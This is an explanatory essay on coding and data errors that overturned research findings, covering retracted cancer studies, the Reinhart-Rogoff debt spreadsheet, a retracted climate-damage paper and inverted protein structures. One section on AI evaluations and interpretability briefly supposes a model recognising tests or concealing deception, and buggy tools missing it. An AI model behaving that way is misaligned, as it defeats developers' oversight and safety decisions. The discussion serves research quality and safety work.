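# Software bugs in research code: the findings they overturned and the lessons for AI safety research

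## What counts as a bug in research code

Most quantitative research now uses software, much of it written by the researchers themselves. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on automatically checking scientific Python code, cites an estimate that over half of researchers develop their own programs. Most of them program only as a secondary part of their work, and they can rarely get an expert to review their code. A mistake in such a program can change a finding while the program appears to work normally.

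In 2016 Sarah Darby of the University of Oxford and her co-authors retracted a paper on breast cancer because of an error in one line of code. The paper compared evidence on radiotherapy from randomised trials with evidence from SEER, a US cancer registry of patients whose treatment was not randomly assigned. SEER held extra variables for women registered from 1990 onward, and the authors meant to adjust for them when comparing women who had radiotherapy with women who had not. According to Retraction Watch's *Error in one line of code sinks cancer study* (2016), the faulty line coded those variables as "unknown" for most of the women, so the adjustment did much less than the paper claimed. Among women who had a mastectomy and whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the published death rate from breast cancer was 1.32 times as high with radiotherapy as without it. The corrected ratio was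 0.89, which means the death rate was lower with radiotherapy.

The authors found the error themselves while analyzing the data further. Their overall conclusion, that registry data can mislead about the effects of a treatment, still held. But the wrong figures had played a major part in the article, and the journal preferred a retraction to a correction.

The printed result showed no sign of the error. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio, 1.28 to 1.36, looks precise, but a confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, not for mistakes in the program. The wrong ratio also fit the paper's thesis about misleading registry data, so the authors would have had little reason to suspect it.

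### Coding errors and silent errors

A coding error, or bug, is code that does something other than what its author intended or what the paper describes. Brodeur et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-examined 110 published articles, and the major coding errors they found included large-scale duplication of observations and the use of estimators other than the ones the article reported. An author may switch estimators knowingly, but the mismatch is still a bug because it misinforms readers, who have only the paper's description to go on.

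Some bugs are obvious because they crash the program. Others are silent errors, coding mistakes that produce a plausible number and no warning. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), which covers the shared software used to build neural networks, explains that no single test can catch every silent error, because whether an output is correct depends on the function, the input and the context of the call. *scicode-lint* calls errors with plausible but wrong results the most dangerous class in scientific code.

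An experiment in *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) suggests how easily trained people miss a bug. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank received data from an invented trial of a teaching programme and had to estimate its effect on test scores. The files used 99 for a missing score, as the accompanying data dictionary explained. Applicants who removed the 99s found an effect of about zero. Those who left them in found a statistically significant effect of about +0.15 or −0.16 standard deviations, depending on which version of the data came first. The applicants had just read about six real trials with effects between 0.08 and 0.16, so the positive figure looked right.

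All the applicants counted here had shown that they could run a regression, yet only 7.8% of those who first saw the positive figure noticed the problem at that point. Among those who first saw the negative figure, which was implausible, 8.8% noticed. Ferman and Finamor had registered this comparison in advance, and the difference is not statistically significant. Using a more precise method that they added after the experiment, they also report that people are almost 20% more likely to catch an error when its result surprises them, but this estimate is of borderline significance. On either estimate, more than nine in ten applicants missed the error at first. They were taking a job test, and an analyst on a research project has longer to look and more reason to.

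### Data errors, disputed methods and fraud

Wrong findings have other sources, though news reports often attribute them all to "coding". In a data error, the code does what its author intended, but the author misunderstands what the data mean. Retraction Watch's *Dramatic impact* (2017) describes another 2016 breast cancer paper on radiation, by the surgeon Quyen Chu and co-authors, that was retracted because of such an error. They had misunderstood the US National Cancer Database, which lacked reliable and consistent records of a key item for the years they studied. Checking every line of their program would not have revealed the error, but the database's manual warned of much the same problem.

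In a debatable method choice, the code does what the author wanted, but other competent researchers would have wanted something else. Research on air pollution includes a case where such a choice can be distinguished fairly well from a bug. A study of the 90 largest US cities used a generalized additive model to relate daily deaths to airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, and estimated that deaths rose 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. A generalized additive model is a flexible kind of regression that a computer solves by repeated approximation, stopping when the answer has settled to within a set tolerance or after a set number of rounds. In the statistics program S-Plus, the defaults were a tolerance of one part in a thousand and a limit of ten rounds. *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (Dominici, McDermott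 and colleagues, 2002) showed that these settings were too lax for effects this small. With much stricter settings, the same model gave 0.27%.

The researchers wanted a finished calculation and got an unfinished one, so the fall from 0.41% to 0.27% counts as a bug fix. A second, equally respectable type of model gave 0.21%, and that further drop comes from a choice of method. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, warned against treating any one model as the correct one. Even here, the line between bug and method is a little blurred. Dominici and colleagues also ran a known-answer test, which is an analysis of an input whose correct result is known in advance. On simulated deaths with a true effect of 0.51%, the default settings overshot by 36% and the strict settings still overshot by 7%. The evidence that particles raise mortality stayed strong throughout,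 but the estimated burden of deaths shrank.

Many disputes involve both coding errors and disagreements about method. The economists Donohue and Levitt argued in 2001 that legal abortion had reduced later crime. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) recounts that Foote and Goetz responded in 2008 with a reanalysis that found both coding errors and questionable model choices, and the estimated effect shrank. Because the model choices contributed to that change, it would be wrong to attribute it to the coding errors alone.

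Usage of the word "bug" also varies. *scicode-lint* counts data leakage as a "methodology bug". Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training data and makes the model's score too high. It is a coding error in the sense used here if the researcher caused it by a slip in the program, but a mistake in the method if the researcher did not know that the two sets must stay apart, because the code then did what its author intended.

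Fraud differs from all of these by intent, which is hard to infer from code. A column of labels reversed by accident looks the same as one reversed on purpose, and a program with no bugs can process fabricated data.

### The kinds that recur

Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, spent a long time working out what other groups had done to their cancer data, and concluded that the most common errors are simple ones. The same few turn up in field after field:

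- A flipped sign. One term in a particle-physics prediction had the wrong sign until Knecht and collaborators pointed this out in 2001, as *Linear Algebra with Disordered Sparse Matrices that have Spatial Structure* relates.
- A shifted index. In one analysis that Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed, the gene in row 97 of a table received the measurements from row 98, and the other genes moved by one row as well.
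- A missing-value code read as data. A study of illness and divorce counted people who had left the survey as divorced, according to Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015).
- A wrong range. A spreadsheet formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt and growth left out some of the rows it should have covered.
- A wrong file order. Scripts for calculating how molecules respond in a magnetic field relied on the order in which the computer listed their files. ChemistryViews, a chemistry magazine, reported wrong results on Ubuntu Linux and on one of two versions of macOS.
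- A wrong default setting, such as the S-Plus stopping rule.
- A faulty scoring rule. A formula for the probability that a patient would respond to a combination of four drugs gave values above 1, which no probability can have. Baggerly and Coombes found that the original team had then rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, so the final scores looked ordinary.

The breast cancer error is the reverse of the third kind, because it turned real data into "unknown". Both errors happen when a script recodes raw categories, which can also go wrong when no values are missing. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a study by Christensen and Timmins in which a line of code assigned zero both to people listed as white in the raw data and to people listed as "other". The major findings changed significantly once the reproducers fixed it.

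### Rerunning, replicating and rewriting an analysis

One way to check a computed result is computational reproduction, which means running the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. If it does, the published figures came from that code and data, which rules out copying mistakes and lost files. Reproduction also puts the code in front of someone who might read it. But it cannot show that the numbers are right, because the same code run on the same data will normally make the same mistake. Brodeur et al. could reproduce more than 85% of the claims they checked, yet found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies.

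Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham used a long-running survey of older Americans and reported that 32% of the marriages in their sample had ended in divorce. Their program marked a marriage as ended whenever the change in either spouse's marital status was "not equal to zero". In Stata, their statistics package, a missing value also meets that condition, so the program marked marriages with missing values as ended too. Rerunning the file would have given 32% again, and several rounds of peer review did not catch the error.

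Two sociologists at Bowling Green State University, I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, were studying divorce in the same survey and got an estimate of 5% with their own code. They asked why Karraker's figure was different, Karraker sent them the analysis file the same day, and they found the faulty line. The corrected figure was 6%, according to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015). After the correction, the main finding, that a wife's serious illness raises the risk of divorce and a husband's does not, held only for heart problems.

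Lin and Brown had in effect done an independent reimplementation for that one number. This means writing the analysis again from its description, without the original code, and comparing the results. Both teams used the same survey, so chance differences between samples could not explain a gap of 27 percentage points. The gap had to come from the code or from a different understanding of what to count.

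Replication, which tests the same claim again with new data or a new experiment, is a stronger test of the claim but a weaker test of the program. If the new result differs, the cause may be a bug or a difference in the people or conditions. If the second team reuses the first team's script, it also copies any bug in it.

Two calculations can also fail to be independent because they use the same software. The flipped sign in the physics prediction came from a calculation in the algebra program FORM, while Knecht and his collaborators used a different one, REDUCE. *Linear Algebra with Disordered Sparse Matrices that have Spatial Structure* raises the question of how much longer the error would have lasted if they had also used FORM, or had given in to the pressure to match the accepted answer.

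### AI evaluations and interpretability research

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It needs a set of tasks, an evaluation harness and a grader. The harness is the software that gives the tasks to the system, runs it and records the outcome. The grader is the code or model that decides whether an output passes, or what score it gets. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the harness copies the program into a closed workspace, passes the instructions to the AI system, carries out the commands that come back and stops the run at a time limit. The grader then runs tests on the repaired program. This software can have bugs like any other. For example, a grader that compares answers letter by letter will reject "0.50" if its answer key has "0.5". Runs can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, and a single pass rate doesn't separate these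 failures from the rest. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can replicate social science studies, sorts failed runs by cause, and its categories include installation problems, corrupted data files and expired time limits as well as carrying out the wrong procedure.

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the billions of values that govern the arithmetic, and no programmer wrote down what they mean. Researchers record the intermediate numbers while the model processes chosen texts, and look for patterns that track something recognisable, such as whether a statement is true. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite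 these numbers as a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature will have one clear meaning. Researchers can then change a feature during the calculation and see whether the output changes as it should if their explanation is right. A script that reads the wrong layer, or is off by one word, will still produce numbers, and researchers rarely have an accepted answer to compare them with.

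Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. A model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere, so developers also use interpretability to look inside it for signs that it recognises the test or is concealing something. If an evaluation harness cuts runs off too early, a capable model gets a low score, and its developer may release it without safeguards it needs. If an interpretability script reads the wrong layer, a search for signs of deception can find nothing because of the bug, whether or not the model is deceptive.

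## Economics: public debt and growth, and the cost of climate change

Probably the best-known coding error in economics is a spreadsheet formula that left out some rows of data in a paper on government debt. The error explains only a small part of the gap between the published result and the corrected one. Most of the gap came from the authors' choices about which years to include and how to average them, which together gave one year in New Zealand a very large influence on the result. A 2024 estimate of the economic cost of climate change had a similar weakness, because it depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan.

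### Growth above the 90% line

In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) compared economic growth at different levels of government debt, measured as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. They used data from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, and sorted every "country-year", such as Italy in 1995, into one of four groups: debt below 30% of GDP, 30 to 60%, 60 to 90%, and above 90%. They then averaged growth within each group.

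Mean growth was 4.1%, 2.8% and 2.8% in the first three groups and −0.1% in the fourth group, which was above 90%. Median growth, which is less affected by extreme values, fell from 2.9% in the third group to 1.6% in the fourth. The paper's summary reported that median growth was about one percentage point lower above 90% and mean growth several points lower. In records going back as far as 1790, mean growth above 90% was 1.7%.

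Reinhart and Rogoff cautioned that they had not tried to establish why debts had built up. They thought war debts were probably less harmful to later growth than peacetime debts. They also noted that Australia and New Zealand had grown well with very high debt, mostly just after the Second World War.

Governments were then deciding how to handle their debts from the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Supporters of austerity, which means cutting spending or raising taxes to reduce borrowing, often cited Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, report that it was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in the Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. The plan called the evidence "conclusive". George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the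 European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the work often. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics*, said they had never advised Ryan and that President Obama's economic advisers had also drawn heavily on their research.

### What the spreadsheet contained

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to replicate the result. Robert Pollin, one of the two economists there who worked with him on the problem, at first assumed Herndon was wrong. Pollin changed his mind after about a month of questioning, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013).

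Reinhart and Rogoff had already put their country data online, with full notes on sources. But the public files did not show which series, years and methods they had used in the paper, so Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the published averages from them. On 4 April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, which closely reproduced the published figures and contained the formulas used to calculate them. Herndon and colleagues posted their findings eleven days later.

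The postwar table listed the 20 countries in rows 30 to 49, but the formula averaged only rows 30 to 44. It therefore omitted Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five of the 20 alphabetically. The formula for the longer historical sample also stopped five rows short, and nobody disputes that this was an accident.

The spreadsheet error removed only Belgium from the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Belgium had spent 25 years in that group, with average growth of 2.6%. Austria and Denmark never had debt that high in the postwar period. Australia and Canada did from 1946 to 1950, but Reinhart and Rogoff had already chosen to exclude those years.

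By the critics' count, the full data contained 110 country-years with public debt above 90% of GDP. The deliberate exclusions reduced this to 96, the number the 2010 paper reported. The spreadsheet formula then left out another 25, so the average was based on only 71. The reported count therefore did not match the average beside it, and readers could not have noticed this without the spreadsheet.

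### One year in New Zealand

New Zealand's debt was above 90% of GDP in five postwar years. In the data the paper used, growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% from 1946 to 1949, and −7.6% in 1951, an average of 2.6%. But the published calculation left out the first four years, so it used only the 1951 figure for New Zealand.

Reinhart and Rogoff then averaged each country's growth over all its years in the group, and took the mean of those country averages. Britain's 19 years in the group, when its growth averaged 2.4% a year, therefore counted only as much as New Zealand's single bad year.

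Seven countries were left in the calculation. Their growth figures were 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for Ireland, 2.4% for Britain, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −2.0% for the United States and −7.9% for New Zealand. (The last should have been −7.6%, but someone had copied it wrongly from one sheet to another.) These average to the published −0.1%. Without New Zealand, the average is +1.2%. With all five of New Zealand's years restored, the seven-country average is +1.4%.

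It is uncertain whether New Zealand's economy grew or shrank in 1951. That year's figure pulled the group's average growth below zero, but the year may have been one of the best in the group. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) explain that their original source put a boom in 1950 and a bust in 1951, while another historical series puts a boom of about 14 to 16% in 1951 and the bust in 1952. New Zealand's official GDP statistics start only in 1955, and Reinhart and Rogoff did not think the available information settled which dating was right.

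Equal weighting by country is a debatable choice, not a bug. Herndon and colleagues preferred to weight every country-year equally, but they conceded that consecutive years in one country tend to be similar, so 19 British years may not be 19 times as informative as one year elsewhere. They criticised Reinhart and Rogoff for going to the opposite extreme without giving a reason. The econometrician James Hamilton, whom Reinhart and Rogoff quoted in their defence, saw no deep flaw in their method and no obvious advantage in the one their critics preferred.

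### The share due to the formula

Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth above 90% with each problem separately and in combination:

| Calculation | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| All available years, each counted equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal weight per country | 1.4% |
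| Excluded years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus the copying slip | −0.1% |

Each of the three problems lowers the average by 0.3 points when it occurs alone, but together they lower it by 2.2 because of how they affect New Zealand's entry. Leaving out the country's four early years has little effect if 1951 is counted as one year among many, and weighting countries equally has little effect if New Zealand's entry is an average of all five years. When both apply, the 1951 figure of −7.6% is New Zealand's whole entry and counts as much as any other country's average.

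The formula error accounts for 0.3 points of the 2.3-point gap, or about an eighth, whether one adds it first, to an otherwise correct calculation, or last, to one that already has the other two problems. (If one adds it between the other two, it accounts for 0.2 to 0.5 points.) If Reinhart and Rogoff had selected all 20 rows and changed nothing else, they would have published much the same finding, because by their own corrected figures mean growth would still have fallen from 2.5% in the third group to 0.3% in the fourth.

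The exclusions and the weighting affected the result more than the formula error did, but the error got most of the attention, perhaps because it was easy to understand and clearly a mistake. The exclusions and the weighting take longer to explain, and economists can disagree about them.

### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error on the night they received the critique. They rejected the other two charges. According to the Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart Respond*, they said the years were missing because they had only just obtained the early postwar data for Australia, Canada and New Zealand when they wrote the paper, and had not had time to clean it. They had since published work that used it.

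Reinhart and Rogoff also pointed to an exclusion that had weakened their case. They had left out Spain from 1959 to 1980, a period of low debt and fast growth, because their sources disagreed. According to them, restoring Spain raises growth in the lowest debt group by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. This counts against the idea that they had picked data to suit their thesis. But they had kept the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its debt was high and its economy shrank in three years out of four. At the end of 2013, Herndon and colleagues complained that Reinhart and Rogoff had still not explained why they included those years but excluded the same years for three growing economies.

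In their May 2013 erratum, Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the formula and restored the missing years, but still weighted countries equally. They gave two results because the data for New Zealand's early postwar years were uncertain. Mean growth with public debt above 90% of GDP was 1.0% with the original New Zealand series and 2.0%, close to the critics' 2.2%, with the alternative series.

Reinhart and Rogoff said that in public they had always relied on the median, and the corrected medians are more favourable to them than the critics' account suggests. With the original data series, the erratum shows median growth falling by one point, from 2.9% to 1.9%, when public debt passes 90% of GDP, as the 2010 paper had claimed. Herndon and colleagues emphasise a fall of only 0.4 points, to 2.5%, but that figure comes from the version with the alternative series. The paper's larger claim, that mean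 growth was several points lower, does not hold in either version.

### Later work on debt and growth

By the time of the dispute, Reinhart and Rogoff had already published a more careful analysis, *Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012). It covered only episodes in which debt stayed above 90% of GDP for at least five years, which excludes most brief episodes like New Zealand's. They found that growth in these episodes was more than one percentage point lower than in other periods. Reinhart and Rogoff put average growth in the high-debt periods at 2.3% and complained that their critics had ignored this paper.

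The two sides' numbers were closer than their argument made them seem. In the critics' preferred calculation, growth falls from 3.2% in countries with debt between 60 and 90% of GDP to 2.2% in those above 90%, again a difference of one percentage point. The two sides disagreed about whether 90% is a threshold. Herndon and colleagues split the top group and found average growth of 2.4% for debt between 90 and 120% of GDP, and 1.6% above that, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop. The pattern also changed over time. From 2000 to 2009, countries above 90% grew slightly faster than those between 60 and 90%, though only four countries were in the top group.

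Reinhart and Rogoff had warned against reading the threshold of public debt at 90 percent of GDP too literally. In a note of August 2010, they compared it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, because a crash does not go from unlikely at 54 to near certain at 56.

Other researchers reached mixed conclusions. In April 2013 the International Monetary Fund summarised studies as broadly agreeing that, above about 95% of GDP, each further 10 percentage points of debt was associated with annual growth 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points lower. Reinhart and Rogoff quoted this in their defence, but acknowledged that a smaller number of equally scholarly papers had found no robust relationship. Supply Side Liberal's economics column *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* (2013) used Reinhart and Rogoff's own data and reported no evidence that high debt slows growth.

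Fixing the spreadsheet could not settle whether high debt causes slow growth. A recession reduces GDP and tax revenue, so slow growth can also cause high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff replied that the high-debt episodes in their 2012 paper lasted 23 years on average, which is hard to explain by recessions alone. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out a longer-lasting problem that both slows growth and raises debt. The evidence up to 2013 fits a modest negative association between debt and growth, though its cause is disputed, and gives little support to a sudden collapse in growth when debt reaches 90% of GDP.

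### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They used about 40 years of weather and income records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, and applied the estimates to projections of future climate. Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%* gives their main result as a loss of 19% of global income by 2049, which is six times the cost of limiting warming to the Paris climate targets. They projected a loss of about 62% in 2100 with high emissions. Both losses are relative to a world without further climate change.

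These figures were about three times as high as earlier estimates. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS, 2025), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, had built the paper's damage function into its long-term scenarios. A damage function is a formula that converts a change in climate into an economic loss.

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang tested the estimate by rerunning the analysis with one country removed at a time. Removing any country other than Uzbekistan changed the result only slightly. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% for 2100 and from 19% to 6% for 2050, as Hsiang told the Washington Post in an article that also ran in the Daily Herald as *This climate study made a big error*.

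They then found that the dataset showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. According to World Bank figures cited in the Daily Herald, the country's growth was between −0.2% and 7.7%.

The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the crash in 2000 to a change of data source. The data from 2000 onward came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. The data for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, which state incomes at purchasing power parity (adjusted for what money buys in each country). Whoever prepared the dataset mistakenly converted these incomes into local currency at market exchange rates rather than purchasing power parity rates. This put the two periods on different scales, so the switch between them looked like an economic collapse.

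One small country could matter this much because regression usually chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. An error of 90 points, once squared, counts 900 times as much as an error of 3 points, so the line shifts toward the extreme values even if it then fits almost all the other data slightly worse. If the weather in Uzbekistan was at all unusual in the years around the false swings, the regression would attribute part of those swings to the weather, and the projection would apply that effect to the whole world.

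This was mainly a data problem. The regression program did what Kotz and his co-authors intended, though one could call the wrong conversion a coding error in preparing the dataset.

In comments that Nature published, a peer reviewer found the paper well explained but had "a hard time in believing the results" because the effects seemed too large. The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

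### The revision and the retraction

In August 2025 Kotz and his co-authors released a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates calculated across a change of data source, and added a term to the model for curved economic trends unrelated to climate. The estimated loss by mid-century fell from 18.8% to 17.4%. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), the annual loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, and damages were now about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

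The critics got 6% by removing Uzbekistan and leaving the model unchanged. The authors got 17% after correcting Uzbekistan's data and also changing the model. Ordinary data from one small country should not raise an estimate from 6% to 17%, so the changes to the model probably account for much of the difference. Hsiang objected to these changes and alleged that the authors had made them to get the answer they wanted. They replied that each change responded to a point the critics had raised, and that the new model's estimate stays within its range of uncertainty when Uzbekistan is left out. But that range runs from 6% to 31%, so the estimate could change a lot and still fall within it.

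The range had been 11% to 29%, and it widened because of a separate criticism. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that the original analysis treated regions of the same country as independent sources of information. The study had about 20 regions per country, and if they rise and fall together, 20 regions provide little more information than one. In the part of growth that the model did not explain, Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean they move in perfect step. After allowing for this, he found that the estimated effects were no longer statistically significant.

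The revised analysis allows for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, on the grounds that there is very little beyond that distance. In the original model, however, Schötz had found a correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart, and only 0.17 between regions of different countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. The correlation depended on sharing an economy, so a limit based on distance misses much of it. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction had not resolved the problem. This dispute is about method and would remain even if the Uzbek data had been perfect from the start.

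Nature decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the oversight, thanked all four critics by name and said they would submit a new version for peer review. Even after the retraction, the estimated damage is large. The critics' own estimate for 2100 is a 23% loss, and the authors still put the damage by mid-century well above the cost of cutting emissions. But they lowered their estimate of the chance that climate damage would cost more than building resilience from 99% to 91%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025).

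### Leaving out one country at a time

A simple check revealed Uzbekistan's influence on the climate study's result. A researcher repeats the analysis once for each country, leaving that country out, and measures how much the result changes. For this study, that meant about 80 extra runs of an existing program.

For the debt paper, leaving out one country at a time would have taken seven short calculations. Leaving out any country except New Zealand puts average growth at debt above 90% of GDP between −0.6% and +0.3%, while leaving out New Zealand raises it to +1.2%. A researcher who saw this would have had good reason to check how many years of data New Zealand's figure was based on, and would have found only one.

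The same exercise might also have exposed the formula error, though less obviously. Deleting Belgium's figures from the spreadsheet would not have changed the average. Belgium had 25 years above the debt threshold, so deleting them should have made some difference, and the lack of any change would have shown that the formula omitted its row.

When researchers check a result by removing one part of the data at a time, each part should contain all the data likely to share a mistake, such as everything from one country, data source or laboratory. The wrong conversion presumably affected all of Uzbekistan's regions, so removing one region at a time would have kept most of the bad data in every run.

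A large change in the result is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that anything is wrong. Leaving out the United States also changes the debt result, yet its economy really did shrink after the war while its debt was high. Dropping a country because the result looks better without it would be a new error. The check can also miss a mistake that affects every run. If a program reverses the sign of every value, the results can agree perfectly with one another and all be wrong.

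## Sign errors in protein structures and satellite temperatures

When a program reverses a sign, every number keeps its size and the output looks as reasonable as before. Such an error led Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California to publish wrong structures for two bacterial proteins and later retract five papers. Another made a well-known satellite record of air temperature show too little warming for about seven years. Each error came to light after a second group measured the same thing, or nearly the same thing, in its own way.

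### How X-rays reveal a protein's shape

Chang's group studied two transporters, MsbA and EmrE. Transporters are proteins that sit in a cell's membrane and move substances across it. MsbA uses energy from ATP, the cell's fuel, to carry a fatty building block of the bacterial outer coat, and EmrE pumps out drugs. Many laboratories wanted to know the structures of transporters because they help bacteria resist antibiotics and tumours resist chemotherapy.

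To find a protein's shape, a crystallographer grows a crystal from a vast number of copies of the protein, arranged in a regular pattern, and directs X-rays at it. Electrons in the protein scatter the X-rays. Because the copies are evenly spaced, the scattered waves reinforce one another in certain directions and cancel in the rest, so a detector records thousands of separate spots. Three whole numbers, (h, k, l), label each spot.

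The wave behind each spot has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves. A computer can use both to combine the waves into an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are. Researchers then fit a model of the protein chain into the map. But the detector records only the brightness of the spots, which gives the strengths, so researchers have to work out the phases some other way.

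Chang's group estimated the phases by soaking compounds of osmium, mercury or arsenic into the crystals. Each spot (h, k, l) has a partner on the opposite side of the pattern, (−h, −k, −l), and normally the two are equally bright. At some X-ray wavelengths, heavy atoms such as mercury shift the phase of the waves they scatter, which makes one spot of each pair slightly brighter than the other. Crystallographers call this anomalous scattering. A computer can use the differences within these anomalous pairs to locate the heavy atoms, and then estimate the phases of all the spots.

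The sizes of the differences fit two arrangements of the heavy atoms equally well, the true one and an inverted copy in which every position (x, y, z) becomes (−x, −y, −z). Inversion turns a right-handed shape into a left-handed one, as a mirror does. Researchers can calculate a map from each arrangement, and when the data are good, one map looks like a protein and the other like nonsense. The signs of the differences determine which map looks like a protein.

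### The swapped pairs

Before calculating any phases, the group used its own program to convert the brightness of each spot into a wave strength. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that the program swapped the values for (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l). A spot that should have been two units stronger than its partner therefore came out two units weaker. Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, reports that Chang blamed about ten lines of code and said he had trusted the program's output as he would a social security number.

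The effect of the swap depends on which arrangement of heavy atoms a researcher combines with the data:

| | True heavy-atom positions | Inverted heavy-atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signs | Correct map | Nonsense |
| Reversed signs | Nonsense | Inverted map that looks usable |

The swap produces an inverted map only if the heavy-atom positions are also inverted, so Gawrylewski's description of the result as essentially a mirror image of the correct structure is too simple. But a researcher who tries both arrangements and keeps the better map will end up with that combination. The error is still visible in the inverted map. Natural proteins contain many spiral segments called alpha-helices, which turn to the right like an ordinary screw, and in an inverted map they turn to the left. The crystallographer Brian Matthews, quoted in Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud*, wrote in 2007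 that getting such a map "should immediately signal that an error had occurred".

Taking the mirror image of the published models would not have corrected them, because Chang's group had fitted ordinary right-handed helices into a map of left-handed ones. When Jeffrey inverted the incorrect MsbA model and compared it with the corrected one, many of the helices were in roughly the right places, but the chains did not line up. The group had also connected the helices wrongly because the map was broken in the loops between them, and essentially every atom in the model was in the wrong place.

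### Why the wrong models passed

To test whether the swap would have shown up in the usual quality statistics, Jeffrey deliberately reversed the signs in data from two other proteins and ran standard software on both versions. For the first protein, one of the main statistics was 73.5% with the correct data and 73.6% with the reversed data. For the second, it was 64.8% and 64.3%. The results were so close because the software uses the same sizes of difference in both versions, and inverted data agree well with inverted atoms.

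Only the map could have revealed the error, and Chang's maps were blurred. Crystallographers state resolution in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means finer detail. In Jeffrey's second test protein, which way the helices turned was clear at 3.8 ångströms but very hard to see at 4.5, the resolution of Chang's first MsbA structure.

The poor fit between model and data should still have been a warning. Crystallographers measure fit with the R factor, the percentage disagreement between the measured wave strengths and those predicted from the model. They also calculate a "free" R factor on data set aside while adjusting the model, much as machine-learning researchers keep a test set. The first MsbA model had a free R factor of 45%. In late 2007, structures of similar resolution in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, averaged 33%, with a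 maximum of 45%.

The group attributed the bad fit to disorder in the crystal and replaced its single model with 16 slightly different copies fitted together. This lowered the free R factor to 38%. But 16 copies have 16 times as many adjustable positions as one, and at such low resolution there were too few measurements even for a single copy. Two other decisions probably made the fit look better than it was. The group chose the set-aside data at random, although its crystals contained several near-identical copies of the protein in each repeating unit, so the set-aside data were not fully independent of the rest. It also discarded the weakest measurements in three of the five structures.

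Jeffrey lists four of the wrong structures beside their corrections, and in three of them the wrong model had the lower free R factor. For MsbA from *Salmonella*, it was 33% for the wrong model and 36% for the corrected one, at the same stated resolution. The wrong model was worse only for MsbA from *E. coli*, at 38% against 31%. The gap between the ordinary and the free R factor was a better clue, because a wide gap suggests that a model has fitted noise. The wrong structure had the wider gap in all four cases, although for one form of EmrE the gaps were close, at 3 points and 2 points.

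Jeffrey also tried a check that the group could have made at the time. The part of MsbA that uses ATP closely resembles a protein whose structure was already known. For MsbA from *E. coli*, the corrected model matched the known structure over twice as many atoms as the wrong one. For MsbA from *Salmonella*, however, the wrong model matched slightly better, perhaps because the group knew of the resemblance when it built it.

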